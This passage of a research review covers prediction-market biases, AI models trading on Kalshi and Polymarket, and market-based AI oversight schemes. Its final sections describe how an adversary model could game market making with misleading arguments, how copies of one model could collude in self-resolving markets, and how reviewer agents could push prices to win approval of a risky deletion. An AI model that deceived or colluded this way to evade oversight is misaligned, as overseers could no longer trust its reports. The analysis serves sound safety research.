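| Sports | 1.10 | 1.05 | 1.04 | 1.74 |
| Weather | 0.69 | 0.91 | 1.20 | 1.37 |

When a is zero, a price of 70 cents corresponds to a probability of about 83% if the slope is 1.83 and about 64% if it is 0.69. Le estimates that roughly half of the variation in slopes across subjects, times and trade sizes is noise, so small differences in the table mean little.

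Politics has the strongest bias in Le's figures but one of the weakest in Bürgi and colleagues' regressions. The two studies cover different periods. Le also leaves out prices below 5 cents and above 95 cents and gives larger trades more weight, so the method of averaging may again have changed the result.

*Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays* (Moshrefi, 2026) uses 23 million Kalshi trades on basketball, baseball and ice hockey games to study the last hours of the contracts. Between 30 minutes and four hours before the end of a game, prices were close to the frequencies with which contracts paid out. In the last ten minutes, contracts priced at 10 to 40 cents almost never paid out.

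The data show that contracts on the likely winner were too cheap. This contradicts Moshrefi's suggestion that traders on the losing side paid extra for those contracts as insurance, which would have made them too expensive.

A simpler possibility is that the bias comes partly from how the study measures time. Suppose a hockey team is a goal behind near the end of a game, and its contract costs 20 cents. If the team doesn't score, the game ends on schedule, and the trade counts as one from the last ten minutes. If it equalizes, the game goes to overtime, and the trade may no longer fall in the last ten minutes. That group would then contain too many failed comebacks, and cheap contracts would look overpriced even if every price had been right. Traders couldn't have used this pattern, because they didn't know when the game would end.

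In weather markets, the bias reverses near settlement, and favorites become overpriced. *Time-Varying Favorite–Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets* (Qiu and Qiu, 2026) studied contracts on the daily maximum temperature in ten cities. Two days before the day's peak, longshots were overpriced by about 1 percentage point. Six hours before the peak, contracts between 75 and 95 cents were overpriced by about 10 points. Betting against these favorites in the last 12 hours returned 51% after fees in a one-month test, but the test had only 184 trades and the interval ran from 2% to 103%.

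These results may have a similar timing problem. If the peak is the moment when the temperature was highest, traders learned only afterward how far away it had been. If the temperature unexpectedly kept rising one afternoon, that day would add many "before the peak" prices to the data, and the favorite would often lose. Le instead counts back from the close of trading and also finds that short-range weather prices are too extreme, so the pattern is probably real, though perhaps smaller than 10 points.

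### Fees, delays and price limits

Some explanations of the bias don't require anyone to make a mistake. *How Do Prediction Market Fees Affect Prices and Participants?* (Whelan, 2023) models traders with log utility whose credences are right on average. Without fees, the price equals the true probability. With a fee of 1 cent per contract, the price usually stays close to the true probability, but the fee is a larger share of the price of a cheap contract, so buyers lose about 17% on an event with a 5% chance and 1% on an event with a 95% chance. Traders whose credences are within a cent of the price stay out, and these are the traders with the most accurate beliefs.

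Fees can't explain most of the favorite-longshot bias that researchers have found. In Whelan's model, longshots are slightly too cheap before fees, while on Kalshi they were too expensive. Kalshi's fee formula charged takers only a third of a cent on a 5-cent contract, and makers lost money on cheap contracts even though they paid no fee. On Polymarket, people who bought longshots also lost money in markets with no reported fee.

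The minimum price could matter more. Kalshi's prices are whole numbers of cents from 1 to 99. If an event has a 0.2% chance, a buyer of "yes" must still pay at least 1 cent, and so loses at least 80% on average. Two thirds of the prices in Bürgi and colleagues' data were within 10 cents of zero or a dollar, but their model doesn't account for rounding to whole cents.

Another cause is the wait for payment. Gebele and Matthes (2026), in *When Certainty Is Not Worth It*, describe a Polymarket contract on whether Jesus Christ would return in 2025. For months, "no" cost about 96 cents. A buyer would earn 4.2%, but only after locking up the money for most of a year. They write the price as

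price = probability × discount

where the discount is the value today of a dollar paid at settlement. A price of 96 cents could mean certainty with a discount of 0.96, a 98% chance with a discount of 0.98, or a 96% chance with no discount. The price alone can't separate doubt from delay. The delay also makes longshots look too expensive, because "yes" and "no" prices add up to about a dollar. If "no" falls to 96 cents, "yes" costs 4 cents even if nobody believes it.

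Contracts priced at 90 cents or more were more underpriced the longer they had until settlement. Gebele and Matthes found that correcting for the discount removed 48% of this pattern at an average discount rate of about 3% a year, and 88% at about 7%. They estimated these rates from contracts whose outcomes seemed nearly certain, so any remaining doubt about the outcomes would make the rates too high.

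Delay can explain little of the bias on Kalshi in the last ten days before closing. Even at 7% a year, a ten-day wait is worth only about 0.2 cents on the dollar. The effect of long waits is uncertain. According to *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?*, the economists Lionel Page and Robert Clemen found errors of 4.7 to 10.9 points for distant events on the exchange Intrade. A two-year wait added far less error among Maresca's AI agents, but Maresca gave them the same information whether the wait was long or short, whereas people on a real exchange usually know less about distant events.

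Some Polymarket events let traders share collateral between related contracts, which frees part of their money before settlement. Gebele and Matthes found that nearly certain contracts in these events traded closer to a dollar, as their theory predicts. But Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe found larger longshot losses in these events, 7.8% compared with 5.9% in others when measured by contract. The first result is about the highest prices, while the second is about average returns. Neither study isolates the effect of collateral sharing, because both compare different events.

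### Taste, judgment or disagreement

The remaining explanations concern the traders. Some may like risk enough to accept a poor average return for a small chance of a large win. Others may believe longshots are more likely to win than they are.

In Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe's data, the 10% of accounts that had favored longshots most in the past made 26.6% of longshot purchases in the following month. These accounts lost 22.0%, while other accounts lost 20.3%. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe see this as evidence against the idea that a distinct group of gamblers with a taste for longshots sustains the bias. But it is a weak test, because everyone who buys the same contract at the same price gets the same return, whatever their reason for buying.

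They also found mixed evidence of misjudgment. Contracts priced between 4 and 50 cents paid out less often than their prices implied, and those between 50 and 99 cents paid out more often, which is the pattern expected from misjudgment. But the errors were largest in the middle, at about 6 points near 35 cents and 7 points near 60, while theories of misjudgment usually predict the largest errors for very unlikely and very likely events. The formula that fits Kalshi's returns would make average credences wrong by only 1 or 2 points at those prices.

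Disagreement between traders with limited budgets is a third possible cause of the bias. Agents A and B, for example, trade at 50 cents if they are risk-neutral and have equal budgets. Their mean credence is 70%, so if such events happen 70% of the time, the price is 20 cents too low even though the mean credence is correct. Disagreement can also make prices react too little to news.

Politics, where people often disagree strongly, has the most compressed prices in Le's data. On Kalshi, prices in large political trades were also more compressed than in small ones, with a slope of 1.74 against 1.19, although Le couldn't confirm this on Polymarket. Le says the evidence is consistent with disagreement causing the compression but can't establish it. Bürgi and colleagues doubt that budgets matter much on Kalshi, where the median trade was $35.

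*Fair Odds for Noisy Probabilities* (2018) argues that random errors in everyone's estimates can cause the favorite-longshot bias, even if nobody's judgment is systematically biased.

Traders may also prefer to bet that something will happen. *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets* (Bartlett, 2026) found in 41.6 million Kalshi trades that people bet too much on "yes" in markets that mostly settle "no." "Yes" is usually the cheap side there, so a preference for it would look like a preference for longshots. Bürgi and colleagues' regressions give this explanation some support. Where only one of several contracts could win, their fitted line shows "yes" overpriced at every price. Across all their markets, though, expensive "yes" contracts were underpriced, which a preference for "yes" can't explain.

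### Why the price cannot show which is at fault

Suppose again that 5-cent contracts pay out 3% of the time. Traders might have a credence of 5% and pay what they think the contract is worth. They might instead have a credence of 3% and pay 2 cents extra for the excitement. Or their mean credence might be 3%, with budgets or attitudes to risk pushing the price up. All three explanations are consistent with the same price and payout frequency.

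As with a single agent's bets, more data of the same kind won't help, because a theorist can fit the data with either suitable credences or suitable tastes. Bürgi and colleagues' value for β has the same problem, because they assume that traders care only about expected profit. Their model can therefore only represent extra willingness to pay for longshots as a mistaken belief.

In *Explaining the Favorite–Long Shot Bias*, a 2010 study of American horse racing, the economists Erik Snowberg and Justin Wolfers tried to solve the problem by fitting two models to simple bets on the winner, one based on bettors' tastes and the other on their misjudgments. They then used each model to predict the odds on compound bets, such as naming the first two horses in order.

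The two models make the same predictions for simple bets but can make different ones for compound bets. Suppose a compound bet needs two things to happen, each with a 10% chance, so it wins 1% of the time. Bettors who judge probabilities correctly and like risk will treat it like any other 1% bet with the same payout. Bettors who misjudge each step, and think each has a 13% chance, will give the combination about a 1.7% chance, which can differ from the probability they would give a single horse with a 1% chance. Snowberg and Wolfers found that the misjudgment model predicted the compound odds better.

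Their result is evidence about people at racetracks, and it depends on bettors judging the steps separately. They also compare only two explanations, so their result doesn't show how much disagreement contributes to the bias.

Kalshi now sells compound bets, called parlays, which pay only if several events all happen. Moshrefi compared their prices with the product of the prices of the individual bets, using games far enough from the end that the individual prices were accurate. Typical parlays on two to four games cost about as much as that product, but those on eight games cost 7% more and those on eleven cost 31% more. The higher prices could reflect misjudgment, a taste for large payouts or a seller's markup, and Moshrefi couldn't tell which.

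### What carries over to AI agents

People and bots trade in the same markets on both exchanges, and these studies do not separate them. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe can follow an account over time but cannot tell whether a person or a program controls it. The bias the studies measure is what remains after some traders have profited from reducing it. A market of only AI agents could have a smaller bias because it would lack the people who overpay for longshots. It could also have a larger one if the agents shared an error, since nobody would be there to bet against it.

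The effects of an exchange's rules should carry over most directly to markets among AI agents. An AI agent that wants money also has to pay the fee, wait for settlement and buy at a whole number of cents. Human tastes and misjudgments may not carry over, but the bias can appear without them. The most capable models are often close to risk-neutral, and if such agents disagree and have fixed budgets, they can produce the same bias even when they have no taste for gambling and their mean credence is correct. Finding the bias in an AI market would therefore not show that the agents overestimate unlikely events.

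The operator of an AI market has an advantage over researchers who study public exchanges, because it can ask every agent for a probability before it trades. This splits the error in two:

price − frequency = (price − mean credence) + (mean credence − frequency)

If 5-cent contracts pay out 3% of the time and the agents' mean stated probability is 4%, half of the 2-point error comes from the betting and half from the agents' judgment. This split is accurate only if the agents act on the probabilities they state, which they may not.

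An operator would also need roughly 475 independent contracts priced at 5 cents to tell with reasonable confidence that they pay out 3% of the time rather than the 5% their price implies. Ten contracts on the same election would provide much less evidence than ten independent ones because their outcomes are related.

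## AI agents trading with real money

Besides forecasting, an AI agent on a public exchange has to choose a market, a side and a stake, get its order filled, and decide whether to sell before the result is known. Any of these steps can keep its bet from reflecting its forecast, so its profits can be a poor guide to how well it forecasts.

### Six models on Kalshi

*Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave six models $10,000 each to trade on Kalshi from January 12 to March 9, 2026, and all six lost money. Every 15 to 45 minutes, each model received current prices, its own positions and its recent results. It could then search the web, keep notes and place orders on contracts from a fixed list of 29 series.

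| Model | Return after 57 days | Trades | Settled positions that won |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | −16.0% | 361 | 30.9% |
| Grok 4.20 | −20.0% | 424 | 51.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | −20.5% | 452 | 48.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −25.9% | 886 | 41.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −30.5% | 664 | 28.8% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | −30.8% | 129 | 15.4% |

The last column is hard to interpret without the prices. Zhang and colleagues treat 50% as the result of guessing, but a trader who buys at 10 cents breaks even by winning 10% of the time, while one who buys at 80 cents must win 80%. GLM-4.7 lost the least even though fewer than a third of its settled positions won. The results also provide little evidence about most subjects, because 71% to 97% of each model's settled positions were bets on the weather.

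Trading costs could explain much of the losses. The models closed between 51% and 83% of their positions early, and their orders had to be filled immediately. *PredictionMarketBench* (Arora and Malpani, 2026) gives Kalshi's fee for such orders as 7% × price × (1 − price), which is 1.75 cents on a 50-cent contract. Zhang and colleagues report that the gap between buying and selling prices is often 2 to 5 cents. Buying a 50-cent contract and then closing the position would therefore cost about 5.5 to 8.5 cents, or 11% to 17% of the money staked, even if the price never moved. An account that turned over its whole balance twice in this way would lose roughly 21% to 31% to trading costs, however good its forecasts were.

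Arora and Malpani show that the amount an agent trades can greatly affect its losses. They replayed four Kalshi events with a small model, GPT-4.1 nano, and with a program that traded at random. The model lost 2.77% and the random trader 0.13%, but the model traded 25 times as many contracts. It lost 5.3 cents per contract, slightly less than the random trader's 6.2 cents.

Luck and timing also affected the returns on the Kalshi accounts. Grok 4.20 gained 10.9% in an earlier 23-day run. In the main run it was up 15.5% on February 6 and would have shown a profit if the test had ended then, but on February 11 it lost 9% in a few hours when several related bets settled against it.

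### Written advice and hard limits

The prompts advised the models on how to size bets and told them to trade only when they expected a profit. The software also blocked any order that a model couldn't pay for or that would put more than 15% of its account into one market. According to *Beyond Forecasting*, the models often ignored the written advice, and only the software limits worked. Zhang and colleagues describe both kinds of control but don't report how often a model went against the advice.

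Hard limits on bet size make stakes less informative. Suppose an agent with log utility can buy a contract at 60 cents. It would stake 25% of its bankroll if its credence were 0.7 and 75% if its credence were 0.9. With a 15% limit, it would stake 15% in both cases, and an observer could infer only that its credence is at least 0.66. The limit also applied to each market separately, so it couldn't prevent losses like the one on February 11, when several related bets failed together.

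For the last four weeks, the same six models had real-money accounts on Polymarket, where they could search for markets themselves. They lost only 1.1% on average. They may have chosen better markets, but these returns are percentages of the whole account, so a model could also limit its losses by betting little. Grok 4.1 Fast, for example, broke even because it never traded.

### Accurate forecasts that lose money

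Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025) compared forecasts and returns more directly in *LLM-as-a-Prophet*. They collected probabilities from 23 models for 1,367 Kalshi events and calculated what each model would have earned under a fixed betting rule. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25.

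GPT-5's forecasts scored 0.184 for accuracy and the market price scored 0.187 (lower is better), a difference well within the margin of error. GPT-5 would still have lost money, getting back 94.3 cents for each dollar staked. Claude Sonnet 4 forecast less accurately than Grok 4 (0.194 against 0.189) but would have got back more per dollar, 90.9 cents against 86.4, though these margins of error overlap too.

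The rule bet $1 on every market, taking whichever side the model's forecast favored, however small the disagreement with the price. Suppose one contract costs 50 cents and has a true probability of 70%, which the model forecasts exactly. Another costs 5 cents and has a true probability of 3%, but the model forecasts 6%. On average, $1 spent on the first contract gains 40 cents and $1 spent on the second loses 40 cents. The error of three percentage points cancels the whole profit, even though the model's forecasts are much more accurate overall than the prices, because $1 buys 20 of the cheap contracts, each worth 2 cents less than it costs.

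Gu, Kagan and colleagues (2026), in *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?*, derive a betting rule that avoids this problem. Let f be the forecast, π the price and t the true probability. If the forecaster buys f − π contracts (selling if this is negative), its expected profit before trading costs is (f − π)(t − π). Twice that profit can be written as

(t − π)² − (t − f)² + (f − π)²

The difference between the first two squares measures how much more accurate the forecast is than the price, and the last square is never negative. A forecaster that is more accurate than the market on average therefore has a positive expected profit if it can trade close to the quoted prices. In the example, it would buy 0.2 of the 50-cent contract for every 0.01 of the 5-cent contract, so its mistake would cost almost nothing.

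The formula also explains how a worse forecaster can make money. Suppose agent A has a credence of 0.9, the price is 50 cents and the true probability is 0.6. The price is closer to the truth than A's credence is, but A still gains 10 cents on average for each contract it buys, because the true probability is above the price. Profit on a single bet depends on whether the agent is right that the price is too low or too high, so it is weak evidence of how close the agent's credence is to the truth.

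Kelly betting doesn't have the same guarantee, because it treats the forecast as the true probability. Gu and colleagues give an example with three outcomes in which the forecast has a better Brier score than the market, but a Kelly bettor loses 28 cents per dollar on average.

### Being right more often and earning less

*PolyBench* (Cheng, Liu and Long, 2026) tested seven models on Polymarket prices, news and order books recorded in one week of February 2026. The models made 36,165 predictions, and a simulation filled their orders from the offers available at the time. Each stake was $10 multiplied by the model's stated confidence. Only two models made a profit. Gemini 3 Flash was right on 75.0% of its trades and earned 6.2%, while MiMo-V2-Flash was right on 62.1% and earned 17.6%.

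The largest jumps in these returns came from a few successful bets on unlikely events, each returning more than 1,000%, so the profits may be luck. MiMo's average return per trade was only 0.02 times the standard deviation of its returns. Even if all of its roughly 5,100 predictions had led to independent trades, its average would be only about 1.4 standard errors above zero.

The models' stated confidence hardly helps to explain the results, because it averaged between 0.81 and 0.87 for every model while accuracy ranged from 43% to 75%. Cheng and colleagues also discarded trades with a stated confidence below 0.6. If that number is the model's probability of winning, the rule excludes some very good bets, such as buying at 10 cents a contract that has a 30% chance of paying $1. If it means something else, it can't be used as the model's credence.

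The size of the stakes also affected returns. When Cheng and colleagues raised the base stake from $10 to $1,000, the orders used up the best offers and the rest had to be filled at worse prices. Returns fell sharply for both profitable models, although their forecasts were the same.

### One set of forecasts, five betting rules

*Beyond Forecasting* isolates the effect of the betting rule by keeping the forecasts fixed. It calculates what five rules would have earned from the archived forecasts of Raven-Agent, an AI agent that had traded on Polymarket. It counts a contract as having an edge when the agent's estimate of the contract's probability of winning was above the price.

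| Rule | Trades | Return on money staked | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 on every forecast with an edge | 58 | −10.7% | −24.7% to +3.2% |
| Stakes proportional to the edge | 58 | −55.5% | −71.8% to −29.2% |
| $10 if the edge is over 5 points | 48 | −9.3% | −25.1% to +6.8% |
| $10 on trades that pass all risk checks | 42 | −4.7% | −20.6% to +11.5% |
| A quarter of the Kelly stake on trades that pass all risk checks | 42 | +15.9% | +3.8% to +30.0% |

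The risk checks rejected trades when the market data were out of date, the model's confidence was low, few contracts were on offer, or the agent already had too much money staked on the same event.

The agent's forecasts were poor, with a Brier score of 0.329, when always answering 50% would have scored a better 0.25. Even the forecasts behind the 42 selected trades scored 0.258. Someone might judge the agent a good forecaster from the 15.9% profit alone, or a hopeless one from the 55.5% loss alone.

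The size of an edge was a poor predictor of which bets would win. A large gap between forecast and price can mean that the agent has information the price doesn't reflect, or that the agent has made a large mistake. But mistakes alone don't explain a loss of 55.5%, because bets at correct prices would have broken even on average before costs, whatever their size. The contracts with the largest edges must have paid out less often than their prices implied, perhaps because several related bets lost together.

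The samples are too small to show which rule is best. Removing any single trade leaves the quarter-Kelly return between 12.7% and 19.0%, but this doesn't test the effect of removing a group of related trades. The intervals don't account for related trades either, since they treat all trades as independent. Some contracts hadn't settled, so the calculation used their current prices. Adding 90 trades from an earlier deployment, at $10 each, gave a return of 5.9% on 132 trades, with an interval from −4.5% to +16.1%.

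It is also unclear why the quarter-Kelly rule did better, because the replay didn't test quarter-Kelly stakes without the risk checks, or edge-proportional stakes with them. For an edge of 10 points, Kelly betting stakes 4.5 times as much at a price of 80 cents as at 10 cents, while the edge-proportional rule stakes the same amount at both prices. The profit could therefore have come partly from putting more money on likely outcomes.

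The replay is more useful as a warning about inferring credences from stakes. In March 2026, Raven-Agent considered a contract that would pay if crude oil did not reach $100 by the end of the month. The contract cost 34.6 cents and the agent gave it an 82% chance of paying. Its rule suggested staking 18.1% of its bankroll. An observer who knew the rule could recover the agent's probability:

0.346 + 4 × 0.181 × (1 − 0.346) = 0.82

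An observer who assumed full Kelly betting would leave out the 4 and get a probability of 0.46. If the agent had staked a flat $10, the observer could infer only that its probability was above 0.346. Even the right formula would give too low a probability if a limit had reduced the stake.

### Scoring the forecasts themselves

In *Foresight Arena*, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) argue that profit is the wrong measure of forecasting ability because it also depends on timing, bet size and appetite for risk. An agent with accurate probabilities can lose money by trading at bad moments, and one with no special knowledge can profit by betting on near-certainties. For example, an agent that buys 20 unrelated contracts at 97 cents, each with a 97% chance of paying, has a 54% chance of winning all 20 bets.

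In the proposed alternative, agents submit probabilities instead of placing bets. Before a deadline, each agent publishes a code that fixes its forecasts without revealing them, and it reveals them afterward. This prevents agents from copying each other or changing their answers. Each agent's score is the market's Brier score minus its own, so a positive score means the agent was more accurate than the market price. Bet size and trading skill don't affect the score.

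Between January and April 2026, five models each made about 350 forecasts on Polymarket questions. Claude Opus 4.5 beat the market by 0.005, GPT-5.2 by 0.004 and Gemini 3 Pro by 0.003. Grok 4.1 was worse than the market by 0.002 and GLM-4.7 by 0.008. Over roughly the same period, six models traded on Kalshi. GLM-4.7 lost the least money of the six, and Claude Opus 4.5 lost over a quarter of its account. The comparison is imperfect because the questions were different and Kalshi's were mostly about the weather, but there is no sign here that the better forecasters traded better.

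The differences between the models are also too small to trust. If an agent's forecasts are typically 15 percentage points from the price on events with nearly even odds, its advantage on a single forecast has a standard deviation of about 0.15. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov calculate that it would take about 350 forecasts to detect an average advantage of 0.02 and over 5,500 to detect one of 0.005.

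One limit of scoring is that the agents could look up the market price before they answered. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov found from the agents' published reasoning that Grok 4.1 and GLM-4.7 relied heavily on the price. A good score also shows only that an agent's stated probabilities are accurate, not that the agent would bet on them. In tests of single agents, decisions have not always matched stated probabilities.

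### Founders who report large profits

In August 2026, the writer Scott Alexander reported very different accounts from the founders of two forecasting startups on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. Preseen's founder told him that its AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. FutureSearch's founder said its AI was beating the stock market by 25% and had beaten Kalshi and Polymarket by similar margins. Alexander believes them, but both founders were describing their own products, and he gives no trading records.

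If the Kalshi story is accurate, luck is an unlikely explanation. With fair bets and no added money, the chance of turning $35 into $2 million is at most 35 in 2,000,000, or about 1 in 57,000. Tens of thousands of people would have had to try before one success became likely. The stock market result could much more easily be luck, as Alexander says.

In July 2026, Gu and colleagues reported that an AI agent using their betting rule had made a profit with real money in a month-long test on Kalshi. They call the results preliminary, and one of the researchers works for Kalshi's research arm.

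These profits are compatible with the losses in *Prediction Arena*. Before fees, one trader's gain on an exchange is another's loss, so a few agents can do very well while most lose. The startups also build systems around the models, with their own tools and research steps. The forecasting site Metaculus estimated that such systems gave an advantage equal to about nine months of progress in the underlying models. The six models on Kalshi had only basic tools and could trade only contracts on a fixed list.

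Alexander suggests that speed matters more than exceptional forecasts. A skilled person may need hours to find and analyze a mispriced contract, and can then bet only a few thousand dollars before the price corrects. An AI can do this in hundreds of markets every week. *PolyBench* found the best returns at small stakes, which fits this explanation. It would also explain why the founder did not expect to repeat the feat. He told Alexander that his AI had already taken the easy money on Kalshi and that rivals with similar systems were now competing for it.

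The forecasting competitions Alexander describes support a modest view of the AI's accuracy. Preseen's system came third in the spring Metaculus Cup, behind two people, and was 40th partway through the summer one. An agent can profit without being the best forecaster if it finds enough wrong prices.

Founders' accounts also suffer from a selection effect, because those whose agents lost money have little reason to talk about it. The published tests are limited by their use of older models. Zhang and colleagues also tried four newer models with simulated money, but for only three days. The models' returns on Polymarket ranged from −10% to +6%, which is almost no evidence of how they would do over several months.

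### What an agent's trade reveals

When an agent buys a contract to hold until it settles, an observer can infer that its credence is above the price. That inference can fail on these exchanges because agents can sell early. The prompt in *Prediction Arena* included the option of selling before the result to profit from price movements. An agent with a credence of 0.4 might buy at 45 cents because it expects the price to rise to 55. The models closed most of their positions early, so many of their purchases could have been bets on the price rather than on the outcome.

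Recording an agent's reasons and probability before each trade would help, but few studies do both. Raven-Agent's archive is an exception. Zhang and colleagues kept the models' full reasoning but don't report the probabilities behind the trades, and they leave that analysis for future work. Without the probabilities, nobody can tell whether a losing trade came from a bad forecast, a bad stake or a badly timed exit.

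The exchange's price is even weaker evidence of what the agents believe, because other traders set most of it. Suppose the six models had put their combined $60,000 into a market where other traders had $10 million, and everyone had log utility. If the models' credences were all 0.9 and everyone else's were 0.5, the price would be 50.2 cents. Zhang and colleagues say the models' actual positions were too small to affect prices materially.

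Agreement between an agent's forecast and the price is weak evidence too, because the agent may have started from the price. In the crude oil example, Raven-Agent began with the market's 65.4% probability that oil would reach $100 and lowered it step by step to 18%. If it had found no reason to adjust, its forecast would have matched the price, and a reader couldn't have inferred from the match what the agent would have believed without seeing the market.

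## Using agent markets for forecasting and oversight

An organization that sets up its own market can choose the agents, their bankrolls and the rules. It can also ask questions that no public exchange would list, such as whether an AI system's answer is true or whether an action it plans is safe. Researchers have proposed markets for this, but the price in these designs does not always measure what the traders believe about the question.

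### Predicting what a judge will conclude

*AI safety via market making* (Hubinger, 2020) proposes a way to train a model on questions that people find hard to judge. It uses two models and a human judge. For a yes-or-no question, the procedure has four steps:

1. The first model, M, predicts the probability that the judge will give to "yes" after reading all the arguments.
2. The second model, the adversary, writes the argument that it expects to change M's prediction the most.
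3. M reads the argument and predicts again. The two models repeat these steps until the prediction stops changing.
4. The judge reads all the arguments and gives a probability.

The developer trains M to match the judge's final probability and trains the adversary to cause large changes. After training, the developer discards the adversary and uses M to answer questions.

Hubinger's proposal resembles a market in which a trader can influence the event being bet on. Suppose a "yes" contract costs 60 cents and pays $1 if the event happens, and the trader has $60. If the trader can raise the event's probability to 80%, buying 100 "yes" contracts first earns $20 on average. If the trader can lower it to 40%, buying 150 "no" contracts at 40 cents each first earns $30 on average. The price is stable only when no available action would change the probability. In the proposal, the actions are arguments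 and the event is the judge's conclusion, so a stable prediction approximates what the judge would believe after hearing every argument.

M's prediction can therefore differ from its credence in the answer. If M is 95% sure that a proof is correct but expects the judge to remain undecided, the accurate prediction is 50%. Hubinger acknowledges that the judge may also find false arguments more convincing than true ones. As a partial remedy, the adversary can question saved copies of itself from earlier rounds. It earns a reward for exposing an earlier lie because this moves the prediction back, but the reward deters only lies that the adversary can expose.

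The adversary must also care only about its next argument. Suppose its reward is the size of the change in M's prediction, which starts at 50%, and it has evidence that would raise the prediction to 90%. Presenting the evidence at once earns 0.4. An adversary that plans ahead could first lower the prediction to 20% with a misleading argument and then present the evidence, earning 0.3 + 0.7 = 1.0. Hubinger thinks overseers could prevent this, because detecting whether a model plans ahead at all should be easier than detecting how far ahead it plans.

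A related method, debate, has two models argue for opposing answers in front of a judge. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) suggests that debate and market making may be much the same in practice. A commenter on Hubinger's post argued that debate requires less of the judge. Suppose the question is the sum of 1,024 numbers, and the judge can check only one addition at a time. In a debate, one model gives a subtotal for each half and the other disputes one of them. Repeating this on the disputed half narrows the disagreement to a single number in ten steps. In market making, the judge must work out the total from the arguments, which takes 1,023 additions.

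The arguments could be shorter if they cited M's own predictions for the two halves. M would learn small sums first and build on them. This works for addition because each half is clearly an easier question. But the question of whether an action is safe may not break down into easier ones, and M's predictions could support one another in a circle.

### A test without bets

*From Competition to Coordination* (Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues, 2025) tests a simplified version with 16 language models. One copy of a model acts as the market maker and gives a claim, its reasoning and a number from 0 to 1. Another copy acts as the trader and writes one sentence meant to move that number as far as possible. The market maker then answers again after seeing the trader's arguments. The process stops after ten answers, or once the last three numbers are within 0.2 of one another.

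The table shows how much accuracy changed, in percentage points, between the market maker's first and last answers.

| Test | GPT (5 models) | Qwen3 (7 models) | Llama 3 (4 models) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions | +2.7 | +6.1 | +5.0 |
| Everyday dilemmas | +1.2 | +6.1 | +1.1 |
| Common sense | +1.0 | +6.7 | +0.9 |
| Moral intuitions | +1.8 | +6.0 | +0.7 |
| Fairness | −1.0 | +10.0 | −0.9 |

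The averages combine very different results from individual models. Qwen3 8B gained between 11 and 18 points on every test, while gpt-oss-120b, the largest open OpenAI model included, got slightly worse on four of the five tests. Most of Llama's gain on misconceptions came from one model, which improved by 17 points.

The "price" in this experiment is a probability that the market maker states. No agent has a bankroll, buys a contract or wins anything. The market maker also answers the question itself instead of predicting a judge's conclusion, and neither copy receives any training. The experiment therefore tests whether a model answers better after hearing objections, and gives no evidence about betting. The stopping rule is also loose, since answers of 0.45, 0.55 and 0.65 would count as settled even though they are still rising.

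The comparison is with the first answer, so some of the gain could come from having another try. But retrying doesn't always help. When Begin and colleagues had a model revise its own answers over three rounds, its accuracy on the same test of misconceptions fell from 76.4% to 67.2%.

### Paying agents when nobody can check the answer

A bet normally needs an outcome to settle it. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, propose settling bets by the forecast of a later agent that knows more. Agents arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts and add their own. After each forecast, the market ends with a small fixed probability, so nobody knows in advance who will be last. If an agent changes the forecast from p to q and the last agent's forecast is r, the payment is

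b × [r log(q/p) + (1 − r) log((1 − q)/(1 − p))]

This is an LMSR in which a "yes" contract pays r dollars instead of $1 or nothing. With b = 100, an agent that moves the forecast from 50% to 70% gains about $25 if the final forecast is 90% and loses about $17 if it is 40%.

An honest agent can expect later agents' forecasts to match its own on average, because they know what it knows and their additional evidence should, on average, move their forecasts neither up nor down. However, it might earn more by misleading them, because the payment is higher when agents agree on a confident forecast than on an uncertain one. The agent therefore has a reason to exaggerate and hope that the last agent believes it.

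Srinivasan and colleagues' solution is to place many agents between an agent's forecast and the final one. Each brings its own evidence, which dilutes the exaggeration. The last k agents, whose forecasts come too close to the end, receive a flat fee. If each agent's evidence points the right way 80% of the time, then by their formula 21 later agents are enough to ensure that the final forecast an agent expects is within one percentage point of its own credence, whatever it reports. If the evidence is right only two thirds of the time, the formula requires 62. These are worst-case figures, so fewer agents might be enough.

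With enough later agents, honesty is an equilibrium, meaning that no agent gains by lying if the others are honest. The proof assumes that the agents are rational and risk-neutral, start from the same prior, and know this about one another. Every agent must also have some evidence, and the agents' evidence must be independent given the truth.

Copies of one model are unlikely to meet that last condition. If 62 copies have read the same documents, the last one knows little more than the first, and any mistake they share affects the forecast that settles their bets. Copies could also cooperate. If the first moves the forecast from 50% to 99% and the rest leave it there, the first earns about $64 with b = 100, whatever the truth is. A copy that honestly moved the forecast back would lose money. Srinivasan and colleagues point out that agents who repeat a forecast earn nothing, but the first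 copy still profits.

An operator with k trusted agents can avoid this by having them forecast last. Srinivasan and colleagues had not tested the mechanism in practice and call such tests the most important next step.

### Deciding whether to approve an action

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) observes that people cannot approve every action an agent takes during a long task. It recommends that people make decisions at points chosen according to risk, and lists AI-assisted oversight as one option. A market of AI reviewers could be one form of that assistance.

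Suppose a coding agent wants to delete a database that it believes nobody uses. A contract pays $1 if the deletion causes no serious harm within 30 days. The operator will approve the deletion if the price is at least 90 cents. If the operator rejects it, the contract never resolves and the traders get their money back.

The traders may gain from approval itself. Suppose an LMSR with b = 100 quotes 70 cents, and a trader agrees that the deletion has a 70% chance of being safe. The trader would lose about $15 on average by pushing the price to 90 cents, but it has a reason to do so if it gains more than that from approval, perhaps because it gets credit for finished tasks. An operator that knows the size of the gain can deduct it from the payment, but the operator may not know it. If the reviewers are copies of the model that proposed the deletion, they may all prefer to see the task finished,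 so they would push the price in the same direction instead of offsetting one another.

The market price also depends on how much money each agent has. If four reviewers each have log utility, a credence of 0.7 and $100, and they trade only with one another, the price is 70 cents. A development team that wanted approval could raise the price to 90 cents by adding one agent with a credence of 0.99 and about $889.

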